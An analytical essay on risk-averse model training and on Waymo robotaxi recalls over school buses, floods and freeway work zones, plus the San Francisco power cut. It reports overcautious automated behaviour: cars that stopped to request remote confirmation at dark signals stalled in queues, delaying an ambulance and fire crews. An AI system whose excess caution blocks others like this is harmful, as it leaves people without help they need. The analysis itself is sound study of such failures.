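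A quantile does not measure how high the risk is in the environments above it. If nine of ten hospitals have a risk of 0.05, the quantile at α = 0.9 is 0.05 whether the tenth has a risk of 0.40 or 0.90. CVaR at λ = 0.9 would equal the tenth hospital's risk.

On photographs from 48 new wildlife cameras, training at α = 0.99 lowered the risk at the worst camera from 5.25 to 3.55 and the mean risk from 1.31 to 0.99. The mean may have fallen because the new cameras were harder than the training ones. On a large set of molecules, the worst risk fell from 16.04 to 7.16 while the mean rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. The worst-risk figure is very noisy, however, because there were fewer than four molecules per environment.

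In both cases, a cautious fixed model performs almost as well on average as a less cautious one, so an operator would gain little from adjusting it. On the coloured digits, however, Group DRO is 42 percentage points less accurate than average-case training where red always means "low". The choice matters most when environments require incompatible behaviour, and there the operator's knowledge of the environment is more useful than a setting for caution.

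### Whether the guarantee covers CVaR

Singh and colleagues also prove a bound for the case where the developer never learns the operator's λ. With n examples per environment and m sampled values of λ, the model's CVaR exceeds the best possible CVaR by at most order 1/√n + 1/√m, with high probability. They assume that the rule for combining risks is linear, meaning that combining the sum of two lists of risks gives the same result as combining each list separately and adding the results.

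The average is linear, but CVaR generally is not. Suppose one model has risks of 0.4 and 0 in two environments, and another has 0 and 0.4. Each model's worst-case risk is 0.4, for a sum of 0.8, but adding the two models' risks within each environment first gives a maximum of only 0.4. Taken literally, the bound therefore applies to operators with λ = 0 but not to those who want more caution.

The proof relies on linearity to show that errors in the estimated risks cancel out on average, which they don't with CVaR. If the true risk is 0.5 in both environments and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the higher estimate is 0.6 three times out of four and averages 0.55.

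This part of the proof can be repaired. Raising every risk by 0.01 raises CVaR by exactly 0.01, and raising only some of them by that amount raises it by at most 0.01. So if all the estimated risks are within 0.01 of the truth, the estimated CVaR is too. The repaired bound would also have to account for training, which picks the model using the same data used to estimate its risk. The published proof doesn't account for this.

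Values of λ that training never sampled are a harder problem. The stated assumptions allow a flexible model to do well at λ = 0.5 and 0.6 but badly at 0.55. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for CVaR itself by proving a bound. At any level within the trained range, the shortfall is at most the largest shortfall at the trained levels plus 2Lh, where h is the gap between neighbouring trained levels and L in effect limits how fast performance can change between them. A developer can shrink 2Lh by training at more levels, but can't measure the shortfall at the trained levels without knowing the best achievable result.

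### An adjustable language model and its cost

Liu and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They compute CVaR over the responses a model might give to the same prompt, rather than over environments. At a level of 20%, the objective is the average score of the worst fifth of responses. They trained one adjustable model at levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at levels in between. One test measures how harmless the responses are, and another measures how positive the model's film reviews are.

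| Average score of the worst responses | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate model trained for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fixed model trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed model trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

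The adjustable model comes close to the separately trained models at levels that were not used in its training. Describing the level in the prompt of a model without this training worked far worse, giving a harmlessness score of 0.98 at the 20% level. These results come from a very small model with 70 million parameters, but Liu and colleagues also tested models with up to 8 billion.

However, the most cautious fixed model does almost as well on harmlessness as the adjustable one at both levels. The adjustable model does visibly better only for reviews at the 80% level, where it scores 0.90 against 0.79, and those scores varied by 0.2 or more between training runs. The harmlessness test also doesn't reward helpfulness, so it doesn't measure what an operator loses when a model is too cautious.

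The extra computation these models need is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. In the method of Singh and colleagues, computation grows in proportion to the number of λ values sampled at each step, and halving the sampling error requires four times as many values. Liu and colleagues draw one level of caution for each prompt from a distribution fixed in advance, as in loss-conditional training. Their method adds about 8% to the time per training update and 1% to the number of parameters, which is far less than training five separate models would add.

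Letting operators adjust a model's level of caution also lets them lower it. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a validated range of levels and logging their choices. The developer or a regulator would then set the limits within which the operator chooses.

### How an operator could find λ

Singh and colleagues assume that operators know their λ, but acknowledge that many won't. The meaning of λ also depends on which environments the developer happened to include. With three sites, models A and B tie at λ = 1/3. If the developer adds seven more sites with the same risks as the first two (0.05 for A and 0.20 for B), A's CVaR at that λ falls to about 0.10 and B's only to 0.21. A is now clearly better, although the operator's site and attitude to risk haven't changed.

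A single number can also combine different reasons for caution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses one setting for aversion to bad outcomes and another for doubt about the model's probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026), which concerns networks that propose candidate molecules, has one setting for how far to look into the worst scores and another for how much to distrust the weights given to those scores. A user would calibrate the second setting from data for each target, so part of the choice can be based on measurement.

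Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study how a decision-maker can get honest reports from a forecaster who can give only a range, such as a 50% to 70% chance of rain. No scoring rule can reliably reward an honest range if the forecaster doesn't know how the decision-maker will use it, but a forecaster who knows the exact rule for using it could tailor the report to that rule. The decision-maker therefore reveals a probability distribution over possible rules for using the range, such as averaging or assuming the worst. This method draws out the forecaster's beliefs but requires the decision-maker to have a rule already, so it doesn't help a doctor who can't state λ.

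Liu and colleagues report that no field has a generally accepted procedure for choosing the level of caution. Analysts follow regulations or compare results at several levels, and in energy planning they often use the worst 1% to 10% of outcomes. Behavioural researchers have instead estimated people's levels of caution from their choices.

The same could work for models. A developer could show a doctor the risks of models A and B at the three sites. If the doctor chose B, that would imply a λ above 1/3. The developer could then offer a choice between B and model C, whose risk is 0.24 at every site, and choosing B again would imply a λ below about 0.58. Real answers may be inconsistent, and Singh and colleagues expect that questioning an operator may produce a distribution over λ instead of a single value. But these questions are about error rates at particular hospitals, which a doctor is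 better placed to judge than a value of λ.

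## Robotaxi recalls over school buses, floods and freeway work zones

Operators of self-driving cars can keep them away from conditions that the software handles badly, which is a cruder control than a setting for caution. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to drive, such as certain streets, speeds, hours and weather. Waymo classes its robotaxis as Level 4. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 car does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only within restricted areas or conditions.

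Restricting the domain changes Q, the distribution of conditions the car meets in use, but not the model f. Suppose a fleet makes 2 serious errors per million miles in ordinary conditions and 200 per million on roads at risk of flooding, where it does 0.5% of its driving. Its overall rate is 0.995 × 2 + 0.005 × 200 = 2.99 per million miles. If the company removes those roads from the domain, the rate falls by a third, to 2, although the software has not improved.

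A boundary of this kind helps only if someone can check it before the car reaches the hazard. A company can look up a rain forecast or a list of planned road closures, but not an unreported flash flood or a power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025. The domain also doesn't specify which of two goals should take priority when they conflict inside it.

Three Waymo recalls involve both distribution shift and context-dependent objectives. Waymo filed them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers floods, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers freeway work zones. No car had to go back to a dealer, because Waymo owns the fleet and changes the software or the approved conditions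 itself.

| | School buses | Floods | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Affected versions | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026 | 17 March 2022 to 19 May 2026 |
| What the cars did | Slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove on | Slowed for flood water, then drove in | Drove into closed ramps and lanes |
| Cause, according to Waymo | Wrong priority, triggered by new predictions | Slowing without stopping, not explained further | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
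| First response | New ranking of goals | Smaller domain | Limits on freeway driving |

The school bus fault appeared with a single software release, which an update removed within three months. The other two recalls cover driverless software going back four years, so the cars may have had these weaknesses long before they met the conditions that exposed them.

### A rule against blocking buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, before the release of 20 August 2025. That release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car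 waiting for a school bus was obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus was still picking up or dropping off children.

The scene was familiar, since the cars were already slowing or stopping for the buses, and neither the buses nor the streets had changed. Waymo had instead changed the information that one part of its software passed to another. For the rule about priority vehicles, this worked like a covariate shift, because "the car is blocking a bus" became a more common input.

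A simple model shows how such a change can expose a bad ranking of goals. Let b be the predicted probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. Let c_block be the cost of blocking one and c_pass the cost of driving past a stop arm. The car drives on when

b × c_block > c_pass.

Suppose c_block is 10 and an engineer has mistakenly set c_pass to 5. While b is 0.1 in these scenes, waiting has an expected cost of 1, which is less than c_pass, so the car waits and no tester notices the mistake. If a new release raises b to 0.8, the expected cost of waiting rises to 8 and the car goes. If c_pass were 1,000, the car would wait at any value of b, because b can't exceed 1 and so the expected cost of waiting can't exceed 10.

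Waymo's software may not score actions this way, but the remedy has the same effect. The updated software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying still for a school bus with active signals, so wrongly predicting that the car is blocking the way should not be enough to make it move. If Waymo had fixed only the predictions, the ranking would have remained, and a new prediction error in a later release might have made the car move again.

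### From the first violation to the recall

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, in which a car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

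Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix ahead of the next regular release, and it reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo reported to NHTSA 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

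The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo did not finish updating its fleet until 17 November.

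The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours until it had done more, which in effect meant a smaller operational design domain. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Waymo declined, saying it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

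### Violations after the fix

By mid-January 2026 the Austin district's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB has published a preliminary account of one of the later cases. On 12 January, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of an undivided road. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

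The November fix could hardly have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly before a person gave it wrong information. Asking a human is a common fallback when software is uncertain, but here it led the car from a correct stop to a violation. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them right behind the Waymo car.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents in the agency's earlier evaluation had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

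Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If 40 of 100 incidents had happened in the first nine weeks and 60 in the following 50, the weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. The drop per mile would be larger still if the fleet drove more in the second period, though school holidays would account for some of it. NHTSA has withheld the totals as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Waymo's reply is also incomplete, because a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a citation.

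The query will also cover what caused the later incidents. If most of them resemble the one on 12 January, the new ranking of goals may be working, and Waymo has a second problem with how its cars and remote agents confirm what they see. If cars are still moving off to clear the way, the ranking needs more work.

### Flood water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in.

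The car had already identified the hazard but responded to it wrongly, so an out-of-distribution detector would have added little. Waymo describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, because drivers behind may not react in time.

The threshold rule for sepsis alarms applies here. Suppose the harm from entering deep water is 100, and the harm from stopping is 2 on a quiet street and 10 on a fast road. The car should then stop when the probability of deep water exceeds 0.02 on the quiet street and 0.10 on the fast road. At a probability of 0.05, it would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road, although the water looks the same.

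If Waymo's software makes roughly this trade-off, either of two errors could have sent the car into the water. The software may have underestimated the probability of deep water, which would be an error in interpreting the scene. Or it may have estimated that probability well but given too much weight to the danger of stopping, which would be a fault in the objective. Waymo has not published enough to distinguish between the two.

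On the day of the event, Waymo introduced a first remedy that further restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This remedy was quick but imprecise. A forecast covers a wide area for hours, so Waymo loses rides on roads that stay dry, and a burst water main on a sunny day would not trigger the restrictions. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the agency required the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

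### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo had tested its cars on California freeways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix, one on the 11th and five on the 19th, drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. Waymo reported that the cars had not recognised the signs. The road authorities had planned these closures, so better information about them could partly make up for what the cars missed on the road. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures and response to them.

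On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. This time Waymo gave two possible causes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a fault in the objective, which needs a different repair from a failure of recognition.

Waymo could distinguish the two explanations by replaying each case in a simulator with the lane marked as closed in the planning software's input. If the simulated car stayed out of the lane, the original car had failed to recognise the closure; if it still went in, the ranking was wrong. Ma and colleagues used a similar check when they gave models the local traffic rule.

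Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. In its first filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, it promised improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July lists three changes: the software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority relative to other freeway hazards, and slows the car whenever it detects that the car may be in one. Slowing the car reduces the harm if the first two changes fail. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

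Ranking goals is harder in work zones than around school buses. A car can stay put for a stopped school bus, however much it delays another vehicle, but no fixed order is right for every work zone. If a lorry ahead stops too suddenly for the car to brake in time, an empty coned-off lane may be the safest place to go. If the hazard is a slow car, or if people are working in the closed lane, entering it is much worse than braking. A developer who simply raised the penalty for crossing a line of cones could therefore cause other kinds of crashes.

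### California's restriction and the November recalls

After the June update, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, responded by barring Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

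KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to be trying to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers adds that this car briefly drove on the shoulder. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", and its spokesman noted that the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions introduced after the events of 18 May.

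Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no car hit anything. It then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had until then used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. The first concerns cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. As of 30 November Waymo had no final remedy, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The company attributes the events to unusual circumstances. That explanation doesn't show whether the software again failed to recognise the closures or again gave something else priority over them.

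The second recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and the car did not stay stopped. An order to wait still applies when the officer is hidden, so the same camera image with no officer visible can call for waiting or driving on, depending on what happened a few seconds earlier. Waymo completed an update to fix this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

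### Crash rates over 271 million miles

Waymo's crash statistics give a very different impression. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with an estimate for average human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
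| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58. They had about 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires of every operator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles, which Waymo reweights by location using the method of Chen and colleagues. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than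 they are.

Some of the subgroup results rest on few crashes. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, having had none in 8.6 million miles. The human rate of 0.22 per million miles would produce an average of 1.9 over that distance, and the probability of having none at that rate is e^−1.9, or about 15%. The combined result for all cities is far too strong for luck to explain. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

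The reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims to compare Waymo with human drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower and its property damage claims were 88% lower, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on police reports, but it isn't fully independent, since Quartz (2026) describes it as a collaboration with Waymo. Quartz also reports that the research has passed peer review. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Waymo does publish enough for others to repeat its main comparison, which David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has praised.

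The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the published comparison can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers on those roads, from which California has barred the cars.

### Why a low average can hide repeated failures

The school bus violations had no effect on these crash rates, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. Even if some violations had caused injuries, the average would have changed little. During the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use, Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles and received 12 citations. If one in 100 such violations had seriously injured a child, the expected number of injuries would have been 0.12, or 0.007 per million miles, which would have raised the rate of serious crashes from 0.01 to under 0.02. If there had been ten times as many violations as citations, the rate would have been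 about 0.08, still well below the human rate of 0.21.

So a regulator can't infer from the average that the cars are safe around school buses, just as 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds didn't mean a classifier could recognise waterbirds on land. The violations also don't cast much doubt on the average, since they make up so little of the driving.

The number of violations also doesn't show that Waymo's cars handle school buses worse than people do, because that comparison requires the share of stopped buses that each group passed illegally. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates for human drivers, but the company's filing doesn't include them. The five drivers who passed the bus in Austin on 12 January suggest that the human rate is far from zero.

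Robotaxis' errors are more correlated than those of human drivers. Suppose seven people reach the same badly marked closure and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of driving into it. All seven will do so once in ten million times. Seven cars that run the same software and receive nearly the same images may all do so almost one time in ten. For a road crew, one mistake repeated by several cars in a night is a different kind of danger from scattered human errors, even if the total number of errors is the same. Shared software also lets a successful repair reach every car quickly. Waymo updated its whole fleet for school buses in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain a city's human drivers.

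### Evidence for approval

Waymo's crash statistics support approving its cars for the city streets where it collected the data, because the cars have a much better crash record than human drivers across the ordinary mix of conditions there. Approval for a particular context requires evidence from that context, which can take a long time to collect for rare events. If a car has a probability p of illegally passing a stopped school bus, the chance that it meets n buses without a violation is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses.

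The August 2025 release makes the task harder because it introduced violations in a situation that the previous software had apparently handled well. A clean record with one version is evidence about the next only if the company can show, perhaps in simulation, that the new version behaves the same way around buses. Testing such contexts separately before each release would be more informative than adding millions of ordinary miles to the average.

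A regulator also has to consider the harm a restriction could cause. Suppose the halt that Austin's schools requested would have shifted 50,000 miles a week from Waymo's cars to human drivers. Waymo reports 3.25 injury crashes per million miles in Austin for human drivers and 0.52 for its own cars. At those rates, the halt would cause about 0.14 extra injury crashes a week, or one every seven weeks. It would also prevent the 1.5 violations a week that the district was counting. The halt would prevent more injury-causing incidents than it caused if more than about one in 11 of those violations would have injured someone.

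Human drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have had none, so the halt would cause about 0.0085 such crashes a week. Judged only by serious injuries, the halt would do more good than harm if more than one violation in about 180 led to one. By the same 3/n rule, 24 violations without a reported injury are compatible with a risk of up to one in eight, so the record so far is not enough to tell whether the halt is justified under either measure.

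The calculation probably overstates the harm of a halt, since some riders would wait or take a bus. It also gives every injury the same weight, whoever suffers it. A city may reasonably accept a few more minor crashes among adults in cars to protect children getting off a bus. That is a judgement about what the objective should be, which crash data can't determine.

Nobody outside Waymo can do this rough calculation for freeways, because the published comparison doesn't cover them. California's order fits that gap in the evidence. It applied only to freeways, and the evidence from city streets still supports the service there. Paoletto reports that before Waymo can return to freeways, it will have to prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Another hundred million safe miles on city streets would not meet that requirement.

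## Robotaxis stalled by the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay home.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, Waymo says it introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

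In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began returning cars to depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall cars. It resumed most of the service the next day.

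Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, an average of about two stops per car, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars mistook stops for cars. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait.

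### What the stopped cars did to the city

The city's transport agency identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes several of them. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. Stalled cars blocked city transit vehicles seven times, once for 41 minutes.

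Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA cautions that the city's records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Emergency call takers received about 40% more calls than usual that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

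Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded what its staff could handle. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

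### When every car is unsure at once

A rule that makes a car request help when it is uncertain delays the car by half a minute and may prevent a mistake. This seems worthwhile for a single car, but applying the same reasoning to a whole fleet assumes that the cars will be uncertain at different times.

If each of 800 cars requests help once every four hours on average, the fleet sends about 200 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number has a standard deviation of only about 14, so staff who can clear 300 an hour will almost never fall behind. If a power cut then makes each car request help once every 80 minutes, 600 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 300 an hour. A request made one hour into the power cut has 300 others ahead of it and waits an hour.

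This slightly overstates the growth, because a waiting car makes no new requests. The queue would level off at 400 cars, because the other 400 would send 300 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. Half the fleet would then be standing still, and each car would wait 80 minutes for an answer. Even if new requests stopped, the staff would need 80 minutes to clear the queue. Such a delay may help explain why reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

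Each request can also delay others. At 300 requests an hour, each one takes 12 seconds of the staff's capacity. That delays nobody on an ordinary day, when there is no queue, but in a blackout it delays every later request until the queue clears. If there are 600 later requests, one unnecessary request adds two hours to their combined waiting time.

Years before the power cut, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied in *Beyond Safety Drivers* how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests arrive in batches. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. If many vehicles needed a remote driver at once in an emergency, the same operators would face 147,000 requests.

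Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a city hearing in March. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details that Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing. The company said it can add operators when demand rises.

The power cut caused a covariate shift, since dark signals became far more common but still called for the same behaviour. The cars handled most of them well. The larger change was in how long they had to wait after asking for remote confirmation. A fixed preference for asking over proceeding works when the wait is 30 seconds, but not when it is an hour. More training images of dark signals would not have corrected this, but Waymo could have adjusted the preference according to the length of its queue,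 which it could measure.

### Waymo's changes and the state's response

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there have the reason the signals are dead and send fewer requests. Marking the region is similar to giving a car its map position so that it can apply the local rule on red lights. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

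Marking a blackout region helps the cars only during a blackout. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. The mayor wrote in a letter, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), that the cars had struggled with growing traffic and crowds even before the show. He asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with major events before deploying them.

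California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already adopted new rules in April. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet. Koopman and the robotics professor Missy Cummings had called for a related measure in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, arguing that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

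Companies must now also report each "vehicle immobilization," meaning a car stopped in a traffic lane that someone has to retrieve or drive away, and whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. Previously, the DMV learned of such incidents only from the news and social media, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo counted 62 retrievals during the blackout, including some of cars parked out of the way, so more than 1,500 of that day's 1,593 stops would not appear in the new reports, however long they lasted. The Public Utilities Commission does collect data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports as confidential, so the city can't use them to plan for emergencies.

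In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They found the answer responsive and approved an expansion of the service in August (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled this outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for road safety. The approval therefore doesn't mean the staff found that the cars would handle another blackout well.

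San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make disaster planning an early priority in its new rules. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, instead covers exemptions, permits, airports and similar matters. The only issue left for the rest of the first stage is the transport of unaccompanied minors.

### A following distance for the worst case

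A car that makes decisions without human help can also be too cautious. Worst-case planning prepares the car for the least favourable behaviour of other road users, just as worst-case training prepares a classifier for the least favourable mix of data. In both cases, the result depends on what the developer counts as possible.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known attempt to set reasonable limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that no car can be absolutely safe, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore requires a car never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It is also meant to avoid over-defensive driving, which confuses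 people and blocks traffic.

For a car following another, the rule gives a minimum distance. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) states the formula, which in slightly simpler symbols is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a before it responds, and afterwards it brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

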